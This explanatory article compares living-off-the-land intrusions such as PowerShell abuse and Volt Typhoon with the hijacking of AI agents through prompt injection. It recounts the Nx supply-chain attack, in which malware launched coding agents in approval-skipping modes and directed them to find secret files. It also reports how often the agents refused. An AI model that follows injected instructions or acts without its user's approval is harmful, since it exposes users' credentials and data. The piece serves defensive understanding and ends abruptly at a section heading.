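# Hijacked AI agents compared with living-off-the-land attacks

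## What an attacker borrows from a trusted tool or an AI agent

Living off the land means attacking a computer system with legitimate tools already on it instead of bringing in malware. Spies and criminals have done this for years, mostly with the administration tools that come with Windows, and defenders have developed ways to counter it. Since 2024, security researchers have applied the idea to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, run programs or send messages. Many companies now have such agents on staff computers and in their office software. Hijacking here means getting someone else's deployed agent or model to work for the attacker.

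### Living off the land and fileless attacks

Suppose an intruder has tricked an accounts clerk into giving up a password and can now log in to the clerk's computer. That login is his foothold, meaning the access he already has to a machine or account before the step being described. He wants the payroll records. He could copy a search program onto the machine, but antivirus software compares new programs with known malware and might stop it. So he searches the folders with PowerShell, a command interpreter that Microsoft includes in Windows and that administrators use for routine work. The antivirus software is less likely to stop this, because PowerShell is a Microsoft program and searching folders is a normal use of it.

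The standard official account is *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. It says the method works partly because the tools are already in place and the organisation trusts them, so malicious use blends in with normal use. The method also leaves few of the usual warning signs, such as the file fingerprints of known malware, and the attacker doesn't need to build tools. CISA's definition covers cloud systems and third-party remote-management software, which can run commands on every client machine in a network.

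A fileless attack leaves little or no malicious program on disk. The term overlaps with living off the land, which refers to the tools an attacker uses rather than the traces left behind. Microsoft's reference page *Fileless threats* says there is no single definition and sorts the cases by what they leave behind. In one of its examples, attackers send network traffic that exploits a flaw in Windows and installs a backdoor called DoublePulsar only in the computer's memory. This attack is fileless but uses no legitimate tool. Attackers using another backdoor, Poshspy, hid a PowerShell command in a Windows database of management data and set Windows to run it at intervals, which is both fileless and living off the land. An intruder who saves a malicious script to disk and runs it with PowerShell is also living off the land, but the attack is not fileless because a scanner can find the script.

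Neither term means that an attack is undetectable. Microsoft points out elsewhere that even fileless malware leaves a lot of evidence, but outside the files that older antivirus products examine. The same is true of a hijacked agent. The attacker may supply a few sentences of ordinary English, which a scanner built to recognise malicious code is unlikely to flag even when they are in a file.

### Where an agent's permissions come from

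An agent works in a loop. The user states a task, and the model produces text that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. An ordinary program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished. The model can open files and reach other resources only through these tools, which run under somebody's account.

An attacker who hijacks a trusted tool or an AI agent usually borrows the user's account. A program that a person starts on their own computer has that person's rights by default. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) quotes the Chrome browser's security documentation, which says that code running as the user "can do anything you can do". Office assistants often also hold saved credentials for mail, calendars and document stores, because an agent that had to ask for access each time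 would save its user little work.

An organisation can restrict an agent more tightly with a sandbox or an allowlist. A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. An allowlist permits only named programs, actions or destinations and blocks the rest. Both methods are older than AI agents, and both work regardless of how the model behaves.

### Instructions and data

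The text that accumulates in an agent's loop comes from the developer, the user, and whoever wrote the email or web page that the agent has just opened. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is hard to make safe. He compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can fully prevent that attack by sending the command and the contents of the form to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

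Language models have no such separation. They receive everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from all of them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score applicants' CVs, and one applicant hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve him. The recruiter supplied the CV as material to judge, but the model may follow the instruction.

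This is prompt injection, the hijacking of an agent through instructions placed in content it reads. The term dates from 2022, and David C uses it a little more widely, calling the CV case "indirect" prompt injection. Developers can train a model to give priority to its proper instructions, mark outside text as data, or screen that text for suspicious content. David C expects these measures to make attacks harder but never to rule them out, because the underlying technology does not itself separate instructions from data. His argument is about what developers can guarantee, so it would hold even if attacks succeeded far less often. Researchers measure how often they succeed by the attack success rate, the share of hijacking attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal.

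Many coding agents take standing guidance from an instruction file, a text file in a project folder. If an attacker rewrites it, even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not help the user, because the agent is supposed to follow the text in that file.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in the system directory where it was kept, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination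 for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on his behalf. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone can induce to use its legitimate authority for them when they lack that authority themselves.

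Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any file name in the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each request, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. By then the rule for when a program could open a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

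An agent that summarises a stranger's email while holding its user's permissions is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can change a compiler so that each write uses the right authority, but a model has no equivalent place for that repair, because its choice of tool depends on the same mixed text that the stranger helped to write. Hardy's remedy still works outside the model, where the agent's permissions are set. If the agent has no right to the billing file, no email can make it overwrite the file.

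### Access, cover and skill

An attacker can gain three things from a borrowed tool: access, cover and skill. PowerShell provides access and cover, while an AI agent may provide all three.

Access means permissions and credentials. An intruder who uses PowerShell gets the rights of the account that runs it, and one who hijacks an agent gets the rights of its user plus those of any accounts the user has connected. Zeki Turedi, a field chief technology officer at the security company CrowdStrike, argues in ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* (2026) that agents therefore reach much further than PowerShell and could theoretically touch every part of an organisation's technology. But an agent's actual reach depends on how the organisation has set it up. An agent that can only read one person's calendar reaches less than PowerShell does, and the remote-management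 tools in CISA's guidance already reach every client machine on a network.

Trusted tools and agents give an attacker cover because their activity looks legitimate. Windows tools carry trusted digital signatures, and administrators run them all day. When CISA's red teams, which attack networks to test them, used well-known living-off-the-land techniques, the defenders rarely noticed. *Living-Off-the-Agent*, a 2026 post by Jason Rebholz for the security company Evoke, describes the equivalent for agents. If a finance department asks its agent for financial data every day, someone with a finance employee's stolen password can ask for the same data, and that request alone would not expose the attacker. Evoke sells a product for this problem, but the problem seems real, since 68% of respondents in a Cloud Security Alliance survey that ITPro cites could not accurately tell agent activity from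 human activity.

PowerShell has no skill, in the sense of an ability to plan and adapt. It runs the commands it receives, so the intruder has to know which commands to give, where the valuable files are likely to be and what to try when something fails. Rebholz thinks an agent can spare the intruder much of this because it already has the connections and the knowledge of the business, so attackers "just need to talk to the agent".

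This is the least dependable of the three. It varies with the model, and Fleshman and Lucas found that a small one built into Chrome was better at carrying out an operator's written plan than at working towards an open-ended goal. Unlike PowerShell, an agent can also refuse a request because of its model's safety training. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) points out that an intruder who relies on a model already on the victim's machine cannot choose the model, so he cannot be sure in advance what it will refuse.

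The value of access, cover and skill depends on where the attacker starts. A stranger who can only send an email has no rights on the victim's system, so if he hijacks an assistant through that email, he mainly gains access. This is the case Hardy described. An intruder with a foothold in the user's account already has most of the user's rights. The agent may give him little extra access, and he benefits from its cover and skill instead.

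### Which uses of AI count as living off the land

Accounts of attackers "using AI" often group together arrangements that have little in common from a defender's point of view. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) includes real examples of several of these arrangements.

In the simplest case, attackers use their own model account. The Google team found a China-linked group getting help from Gemini, Google's model, while posing as players in a hacking competition. Other attackers write malware that calls a remote model as it runs. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental example, contained a key to Gemini so that the model could rewrite the malware's code and help it evade antivirus software. Attackers can also use stolen model credentials, so that someone else pays for the usage. APT28, a Russian state group, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It got its Windows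 commands from a model on the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials.

The program QUIETVAULT stole software developers' credentials, then hijacked AI agents already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. An attacker could also use an on-device model, a language model that runs on the user's own computer without a remote service. Oesch and colleagues built a demonstration attack around one such model, and Fleshman and Lucas built one around another.

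| Arrangement | Whose use of the model | What the victim's side contributes | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own model account | The attacker's | Nothing | The model's provider |
| Malware calling a remote model | The attacker's, unless the key is stolen | The machine the malware runs on | The provider, or a defender who blocks the traffic |
| Stolen model credentials | Another customer's | Nothing, unless the victim is that customer | The provider or the customer |
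| Victim's hijacked agent | The victim's | Access, cover and perhaps skill | The victim, who loses the use of the agent, or the provider |
| Victim's on-device model | The victim's | Cover and some skill | The victim, by disabling the model |

Only the victim's hijacked agent and the victim's on-device model fit the definition of living off the land, because they are the only cases in which the attacker uses AI already on the victim's system. Unlike the agent, an on-device model has no permissions for the attacker to use until someone connects it to tools. In Fleshman and Lucas's set-up, the attacker's own script connected it, using the rights he already had from his foothold.

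In both cases, defenders lose ways to detect or stop the attack. Malware that calls a remote model needs a key, which the provider can revoke, and produces network traffic to a known address, which a defender can watch for. Fleshman and Lucas note that malware using an on-device model needs no key and produces no such traffic. A hijacked agent that relies on a remote model still produces the traffic, but the victim expects to see it.

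### Names for the idea

Researchers and companies have coined several names that do not all refer to the same thing. An early one, "Living off Microsoft Copilot", was the title of Michael Bargury's 2024 talk about Microsoft's AI assistant at the Black Hat security conference. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* contains the slides and demonstrations. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), writing for the security company Cato Networks in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, introduced "Living Off AI" for a case in which an outsider puts instructions in a support ticket and an AI tool acts on them with the permissions of the employee handling it. Their colleague Etay Maor broadened the term in SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI*, presenting it as the successor to living off the land and "living off the cloud". His version includes criminals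 who build phishing sites with AI web-design services, which borrows nothing from the victim.

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States coined "living off the LLM" (large language model) for malware that uses whatever model the victim has installed. Fleshman and Lucas added "living off the local model" for the models that companies such as Google ship to ordinary users. "Living off the agent" appears in Rebholz's post and in Intellyx's *Living off the agent* (2026), an article the analyst firm wrote for Straiker, another security vendor. CrowdStrike's preferred term is "living off the AI land", and according to ITPro the company has observed attackers exploiting legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations.

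## PowerShell and Volt Typhoon: the older attacks and the defences they produced

Christopher Campbell and Matthew Graeber, who had both served on government red teams, popularised the phrase "living off the land" in a talk at the security conference DerbyCon in September 2013. *Living Off the Land* (Campbell and Graeber, 2013) began with a problem in long penetration tests, in which clients pay testers to break into their networks. Security software looks for the testers' tools, and administrators look for the testers. Campbell and Graeber advised using the programs Microsoft had already supplied with Windows. Administrators knew PowerShell and similar programs well, but attackers had hardly explored them. Campbell and Graeber said these programs could record keystrokes, copy password data, redirect network traffic and reach other computers "without introducing a single binary", meaning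 without any new program file.

The talk did rely on PowerSploit, a collection of PowerShell attack scripts that Graeber had started in 2012, but those scripts are only text, which Microsoft's PowerShell runs.

### PowerShell as an attack tool

Attackers had been using PowerShell for some years by then. In *PowerShell Security*, Metcalf (2016) traces public work on PowerShell attacks to the summer of 2010, when Dave Kennedy and Josh Kelly presented many of the techniques that attackers were still using in 2016. In 2013 Joe Bialek released a PowerShell version of Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords and other credentials from a computer's memory.

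In a post about the security features they were adding to PowerShell 5 and Windows 10, Microsoft's PowerShell developers explained why PowerShell appeals to attackers. Attackers who want to extend their hold on a system could write programs in C++, but that is hard and error-prone, and they can do the same work more conveniently in a scripting language. Administrators prefer PowerShell for the same reason.

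Criminals and spies both adopted the technique. Thyer's *PowerShell Logging for the Blue Team* lists several ready-made attack kits and describes growing use by red teams and criminals. *Survivalism*, a 2021 study by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues from Oxford University and Cisco, lists the built-in tools of thirteen attack groups and malware families, nine of which used PowerShell. Poshspy, the backdoor that ran a hidden PowerShell command at intervals, belonged to the Russian state group APT29 and was one of the first state uses of the technique that researchers detected.

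### The LOLBAS catalogue

Windows contains many other programs that an intruder can use. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that Microsoft gives its tools the widest possible range of functions, including half-forgotten ones that can download a file or run code. Security staff call such programs LOLBins ("living-off-the-land binaries"). The LOLBAS (Living Off The Land Binaries, Scripts and Libraries) project keeps a public catalogue of them. CISA refers defenders to it and to similar lists for Unix, macOS and Windows drivers.

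Defenders can use the catalogue to decide which programs to block or watch, but attackers can read it too. Barr-Smith and colleagues added two entries. They also found that the unexpected functions made up less than 2% of the tool use they measured in malware. In the rest, the malware used tools as their makers intended, such as to change a setting or stop another program, so Microsoft can't fix the problem by repairing a few odd features.

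### How common the practice is

Barr-Smith and colleagues collected 31,805,549 files, nearly all of them malware. They obtained reports on about 16 million of these files from VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files on isolated machines and records what they do. They counted a file if it ran at least one built-in Windows tool or a comparable signed administration tool.

| Files | Number collected | Share using such a tool |
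|---|---|---|
| Malware from state-linked groups | 16,232 | 26.26% |
| Ordinary malware, average across six collections | about 31 million | 9.41% |
| Legitimate software | 740,679 | 2.05% |

The figure for legitimate software helps explain why antivirus products struggle. Suppose one program in a hundred on a company's computers is malicious, and a scanner raises an alarm whenever a program uses one of these tools. At the study's average rates, 10,000 programs would produce about 9 correct alarms and 203 false ones.

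The researchers also tested each of ten popular antivirus products against six known techniques, and the products detected 4 of the 60 attacks. The researchers sent the results to the manufacturers and repeated the attacks nine months later, when the products detected 25. They then changed the malicious code but used the Windows tool in the same way, and 19 of those 25 attacks worked again. Some manufacturers had evidently made their products detect the researchers' code rather than the misuse of the tool. Several told the researchers that a broader rule would cause too many false alarms.

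These figures cover automated malware, not people typing commands into a victim's computer. PowerShell isn't among the ten tools the state-linked samples used most, and the top tool was a simple connection test, which malware often uses as a timer. The percentages are probably too low, because some malware stays inactive when it detects a test machine. One of the malware collections dates from December 2019, so the study can't show how common the practice is now.

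### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US and allied agencies attribute to the Chinese state. China denies involvement. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's break-ins on Guam and the US mainland from mid-2021. Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of five allied countries made the break-ins public on 24 May 2023. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

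In CISA's February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, US agencies assessed with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt physical services. They had confirmed break-ins at several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were small organisations with limited security that provided important services to larger ones. In some networks, the agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

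Volt Typhoon's intrusions usually followed the same pattern. The group studied the organisation and its staff, then broke in through a flaw in internet-facing equipment, such as a firewall. It looked for an administrator's password and used it to log in to a domain controller, the server that manages accounts for a Windows network. There it used Windows' own tools to copy the database of user names and scrambled passwords, then took the copy away to crack the passwords. The group could then log in as almost anyone. In one confirmed case it reached an industrial control system and was in a position to move to a second.

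After that, the group did very little. CISA and its partners found that it mostly returned to check that its access still worked and to refresh its stolen passwords. It probably copied the password database from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and it copied the database twice in nine months at another.

This left defenders with little to notice. The group logged in with real accounts, rarely ran malware once inside and selectively deleted log entries. It connected through hijacked home and small-office routers, so its traffic did not appear to come from China. The agencies also believe that in some cases it avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login might have set off an alert. The group sometimes brought in Mimikatz and a program for relaying traffic, which went beyond living off the land in the strict sense.

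Nobody knows how many victims there are. The largest recent count comes from a vendor, the telecommunications company Lumen, which has notified hundreds of victims, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Its lead researcher warned that this was not a complete census. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

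Officials and companies disagree about how well Volt Typhoon has kept its access. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports the US National Security Agency's assessment that the group was not successful at keeping its access. But Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, told reporters in early 2026 that there were compromised sites "we will never find", according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Lee thinks the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but that many water utilities will never have the skills to do so. Dragos sells services in this field, but Lumen's findings from October 2026 support Lee's view that the group remains active. An agency also can't confirm that intruders have left sites where nobody has detected them.

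### Controls on what can run

In the joint guidance accompanying the February 2024 advisory, CISA and its partners warn that no solution is foolproof and that the measures work best together. Several of these measures are much older than Volt Typhoon, and Microsoft built some of them in response to PowerShell attacks.

With allowlisting, Windows checks a program's name, version, publisher or location against a set of rules before the program starts, and blocks it if no rule permits it. If the intruder copies his own search program onto the accounts clerk's computer, it will not start, but PowerShell usually will because many organisations permit everything signed by Microsoft. Microsoft's signed tools can also run an attacker's code, which is why SANS describes them as a way to defeat allowlisting.

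An organisation can write narrower rules that let administrators use these tools but stop the clerk from starting them. CISA's red teams often found organisations that had not done this. They also found that some had made overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft program that runs commands on other computers, because administrators used it regularly. The narrower rules take work to maintain, and they do not stop an intruder who has an administrator's account.

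If staff need PowerShell, an organisation can restrict what it does. A PowerShell script can normally call almost any function in Windows, including functions that read the memory of other programs. Constrained Language Mode still allows everyday commands but stops scripts from calling most of those functions. NCC Group's *Managing PowerShell in a Corporate Environment* (2017) describes this mode as one of several newer features that could drastically reduce abuse if administrators configure them correctly.

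In this mode, scripts that the allowlist approves can run with full powers, and PowerShell restricts the rest. According to the security company Rapid7 (2018), this is the default on Windows 8 and later when an organisation runs PowerShell 5 with the standard rules of AppLocker, Microsoft's allowlisting feature. Rapid7 gives the PowerShell version of Mimikatz as an example of what the mode limits. The mode would do little to protect the payroll records, because searching folders takes only everyday commands. It also has no effect on tools other than PowerShell.

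Removing unused tools is simpler. CISA and its partners recommend listing the software on each machine and uninstalling whatever that machine doesn't need. They suggest keeping one remote-access product and one backup, so that any other is a warning sign. An organisation can also choose a small set of administration tools, record their use in detail, and block or raise an alert on all others.

This works for optional software but much less well for parts of Windows. Microsoft's *PowerShell Security at Enterprise Customers* advises against trying to disable PowerShell, because other programs can use it without its main program file. Blocking that file would inconvenience administrators, and a capable attacker could still use PowerShell through another program.

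### Scanning and recording scripts

Attackers often scramble a script's text so that the script unscrambles itself only as it runs. A scanner that reads the file beforehand finds nothing it recognises. *Defensive Technology* (text/plain, 2024) explains that security software watching files and processes from deep inside Windows sees the activity but lacks enough context to interpret it.

Microsoft introduced the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) in 2015 to let antivirus software check a script after it has been unscrambled and just before it runs. PowerShell sends each piece of unscrambled script to AMSI, which passes it to the computer's antivirus product. The product compares the text with known threats and returns a verdict, and PowerShell then runs the script or blocks it. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* explains how other developers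 can request the same check for scripts their applications run. Any antivirus company can connect its product, and Microsoft later extended the checks to macros, the small programs inside Office documents.

AMSI can check only what an application sends to it, and Microsoft states that AMSI does not currently support Python or Perl. Detection also depends on what the antivirus product can recognise. In the test by Barr-Smith and colleagues, Microsoft's own antivirus product with AMSI detected two of the six attacks at first and all of them nine months later. But a scanner has very little to recognise in a short, undisguised command that an administrator might type every day.

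PowerShell's script logging can copy each piece of code into a Windows log as it runs, even if the code arrived scrambled. The computer then sends the entry to a central server, where an intruder who controls the computer can't change it. CISA and its partners recommend storing logs where nobody can rewrite them, because some attackers clear the logs on the machines they enter, as Volt Typhoon did.

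Logging doesn't stop a command, and for years many organisations did not have it. Thyer points out that Windows 7 came with PowerShell 2.0, which had no real event logging, and that many businesses still used it. The default settings on newer systems rarely capture everything an investigator needs. Some suppliers charge extra for detailed logs, so customers who don't pay may be unable to see certain attacks. Somebody also has to find the few malicious entries among very many ordinary ones.

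### Limits on accounts and traffic

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its work requires. This limits the damage even if nobody notices an intruder. If a clerk has no right to open the payroll records, an intruder using PowerShell from the clerk's account can't open them either.

CISA recommends giving administrators high-level rights only for a particular task and a limited time. It says accounts that control a whole network should log in only to domain controllers, so that they don't leave passwords on ordinary machines where an intruder could find them. It also recommends dividing the network into sections and restricting movement between them. In the guidance's worked example, an intruder steals the password database, and these divisions could confine him to one part of the network even after he had obtained powerful accounts.

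Some accounts must still be able to manage everything, and Volt Typhoon looked for those. In one case it took the login details for a network administrator's account, which someone had wrongly stored on an internet-facing device. Accounts for automated services pose a similar problem because they often have more rights than they need and don't use a second login check.

Organisations can also control outbound traffic with a firewall that blocks connections to the internet unless a rule permits the destination. Databases and domain controllers seldom need to contact the internet, so blocking them by default causes little disruption and prevents many attacks in which a compromised program has to fetch further instructions or malware.

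Outbound rules are difficult to set because many security products now depend on cloud services and need exceptions. Administrators sometimes permit every address that belongs to a large cloud provider, but anyone can rent one of those addresses, including an attacker. CISA and its partners advise permitting only the particular destinations that a service needs. Even a strict outbound rule doesn't prevent an intruder from moving between machines inside the network or logging in through the remote-access service that employees use.

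### Behavioural baselines

A baseline is a record of what normally happens on a network. The organisation collects logs of which accounts use which tools, at what times and on which machines. Software compares new activity with this record and raises an alert when something differs. An analyst then decides whether there is an innocent explanation. CISA gives the example of a typical business user, who never opens a command prompt, so doing so would differ from the baseline. An Office document that starts PowerShell is also suspicious, even though Office and PowerShell are both legitimate programs.

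This is the defence best suited to living off the land, since it doesn't depend on finding a malicious file. *Living Off the Land as a Defender* (Store, 2023) proposes flexible baselines because built-in tools are powerful, rarely blocked and hard to monitor. But a baseline needs good logs and a fairly predictable organisation. CISA's red teams often found that their targets had no baseline. Other targets had more alerts than their staff could deal with. Vulnerability scanners and automatic maintenance cause many false alarms because they regularly do things that would look suspicious if a person did them.

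The people who know what is normal may also work in a different department. Security staff who see an administrator's account running an unusual command have to ask the IT team about it, and in large organisations such investigations can take several months, during which the intruder can extend his access.

### How attackers responded

There is some evidence that these defences changed what attackers do. Gallagher's *AMSI bypasses remain tricks of the malware trade*, written for the security company Sophos, reports that malware developers increasingly tried to disable or avoid AMSI as Windows 10 spread. They would have had little reason to do this if the scans had not hindered them.

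Volt Typhoon continued to use PowerShell despite better scanning and logging. The February 2024 advisory lists it among twenty built-in tools and commands that the group used to explore its victims' networks. With this range of other tools, the group did not depend on PowerShell. Barr-Smith and colleagues found that Turla, another state-linked group, used more built-in tools in its 2018 malware than in its 2014 malware. The increase could have been a reaction to better antivirus software, but the study did not test the cause.

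Volt Typhoon appears to have kept to office hours, which is a more direct response to baselines. An alert for 3 a.m. logins won't catch an attacker who has learned the staff's schedule and follows it. The agencies say only that the group "may have" held back outside those hours to avoid such alerts.

The group also changed its network of relays. In early 2024 the FBI and the US Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a collection of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its location. Kapko reports that the group then relied more heavily on what Lumen calls Silent Train, a system of short-lived chains of hijacked devices that it had been running since late 2023. The group can build a new chain in less than two minutes, and its sessions last about four hours on average, so a list of known malicious addresses is out of date almost as soon as a defender receives it. US and allied authorities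 warned earlier in 2026 that Chinese groups in general were moving towards covert networks of hijacked devices.

### What the intruder and the tool each contribute

PowerShell runs each command exactly as typed, so the intruders in all these attacks had to supply the skill themselves. Volt Typhoon's operators had to learn how each network was arranged, which accounts mattered and how the staff worked. Industry researchers quoted by CISA and its partners saw the operators try out commands, adjust them and repeat them several times. Someone without that experience would have achieved much less with the same Windows tools.

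Defenders can also record each command, if they have turned on the right logs and the intruder hasn't deleted them. After one Volt Typhoon break-in, investigators read the PowerShell history on a domain controller and found that the group had saved a list of successful logins. They could tell from this that the group was studying when and how people signed in. An attacker who hijacks an AI agent may give it only a general request and let it choose the commands, so a log of those commands may not show who wanted them or why.

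## The Nx attack of August 2025: malware that gave orders to victims' coding agents

In August 2025 an attacker hid QUIETVAULT in Nx, a free tool for building and testing software. QUIETVAULT stole credentials and hijacked AI agents. It posted the stolen data on public web pages, so several security companies could collect it and count how often the agents had helped with the theft.

### How the malware reached developers

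Nx distributes its software through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download shared code. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own account of the attack, reports that Nx is installed about six million times a week. An attacker who could publish on npm under Nx's name would reach many computers without breaking into each one, a method known as a supply-chain attack.

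The break-in at Nx was itself a case of a confused deputy. Nx keeps its code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes, and an automated program checked the title of each proposal. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the flaw to 21 August, when Nx adopted a version of this check that could run text in a title as a command. The check had Nx's permissions, so an outsider could use them by writing a malicious title. A security researcher pointed this out publicly the same evening. Nx tried to undo the change the next day, but the flaw remained in older branches of the project. On 24 August the attacker exploited it to steal the token, a kind of password, that Nx used to publish on npm.

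*Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (McCarty, 2025) counts 19 malicious versions of eight packages that the attacker published within about two hours on the night of 26 August. The versions lacked the signed record that Nx's normal publishing process attaches. This helped Nx recognise that they weren't its own, but npm let people install them anyway. They were available for four hours.

At the time, npm ran a package's installation script automatically, so downloading a poisoned version was enough to start QUIETVAULT. Some victims downloaded one unknowingly. Semgrep's *Security Alert* explains that Nx's extension for code editors fetched the latest version of Nx whenever it started. QUIETVAULT ran only on macOS and Linux, and GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that 85% of the infected systems were Macs.

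### What the malware did itself and what it left to the agents

QUIETVAULT's ordinary code took the victim's GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and where developers often keep keys. It also checked for the command-line coding agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in a mode that skips the usual requests for the user's approval. It then told the agent to search the computer for files likely to be valuable and record their locations. Early versions mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets and keys, and later ones targeted configuration and other text files.

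The agent only had to list files. Ordinary code then copied them and used GitHub's official command-line program, which was already on the machine, to upload everything to a new public repository (a project folder on GitHub) in the victim's own account. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the most detailed analysis of the attack, suggests that the attacker chose this route to avoid using a server that investigators could trace. The attack is usually called "s1ngularity", after the names of these repositories.

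QUIETVAULT's use of the agents and GitHub's program was living off the land, but the attack as a whole was not, because the attacker brought in the malware itself. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the incident as a supply-chain attack combined with "attempted" AI-assisted living off the land.

StepSecurity, another security company, called this the first known case in which attackers turned developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply-chain attack, but it is better described as the first known case in which the method worked, because there had been an attempt a month earlier. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* (2025) describes how someone inserted code into Amazon Q's editor extension in July 2025 that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker had made a mistake in the command that started the agent, and Amazon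 said the code did not run successfully on customers' systems.

### The damage

The first phase leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the company's first report on the attack, says GitHub disabled the public repositories after about eight hours, which gave the attacker and anyone else time to copy them. Disabling the repositories did not cancel the leaked GitHub tokens, and almost 90% still worked about a day later. Nearly 80% worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then cancelled most of those, leaving about 5% valid.

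By that time an attacker had used the tokens to enter victims' accounts and make their private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 further secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. In a third phase, beginning on 31 August, an attacker used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

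According to Google Cloud, an employee at one company opened a code editor with the Nx extension, and QUIETVAULT stole the employee's GitHub token. Intruders used the token to get into the company's GitHub projects, where they found the credentials of an automated account. That account could install software in the company's Amazon cloud and had far more permissions than it needed. Within 72 hours of the first infection, the intruders had made themselves administrators of the cloud. They copied files and destroyed working servers and databases before the company locked them out.

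QUIETVAULT had also tried to use an agent on that employee's computer, but the later steps depended on the token and on excessive permissions. Google's publications differ on how much the agent contributed. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes a case where a local AI tool helped QUIETVAULT locate and steal GitHub and npm tokens, but Wiz's analysis of the code shows the malware taking those tokens directly. Mandiant also gives little emphasis to the AI tool's role, and attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

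### How often the agents helped

Wiz collected leaked data from more than a thousand victims and looked at where the AI part of the attack failed. About half of all victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Most of these had Claude, while roughly 15% of victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. The installed agents did not always run. Some users had run out of credit or had invalid login details, and some copies of Claude still required a person to approve the unrestricted mode.

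When the agents did run, Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its attempts failed because by default it could work only in the folder where it had started. With all three agents, many searches covered only Nx's own folder, and the malware then uploaded the same 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

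Wiz concludes that the AI part of the malware sent out data successfully in "under a quarter of cases", but does not say whether this means all victims or only those with an agent installed. If it means all victims, the 250 cases in its sample with leaked files would be just under a quarter, and the agents produced something in about half of the cases where one was installed. If it means only victims with an agent, the success rate among all victims was below one in eight.

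GitGuardian is clearer about which systems its percentages refer to. It found an agent on 33% of the compromised systems. QUIETVAULT targeted an agent on 366 systems, and 95 of those produced the requested list, which is 26% of the systems with an agent and about 9% of all compromised systems. The two companies disagree about how common the agents were, and neither company's figures show how often a list led to anything valuable.

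Wiz checked the roughly 20,000 files uploaded as a result of the agents' searches and found fewer than 100 different valid secrets. Most were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. The first requests had sought cryptocurrency, but Wiz saw no successful theft of it. Of the more than 2,000 different verified secrets leaked in the whole attack, the agents accounted for at most about one in twenty, and ordinary code took nearly all the rest.

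The count somewhat understates the agents' contribution. QUIETVAULT could upload data only if it had a working GitHub login, so every leak included a GitHub token that ordinary code had taken. The agents had to find whatever was left, which was harder, and a single cloud key can be worth more than many tokens. Still, the GitHub tokens opened thousands of private repositories in the second phase, so the attack would have done most of its known damage without any AI.

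### McCarty's reruns

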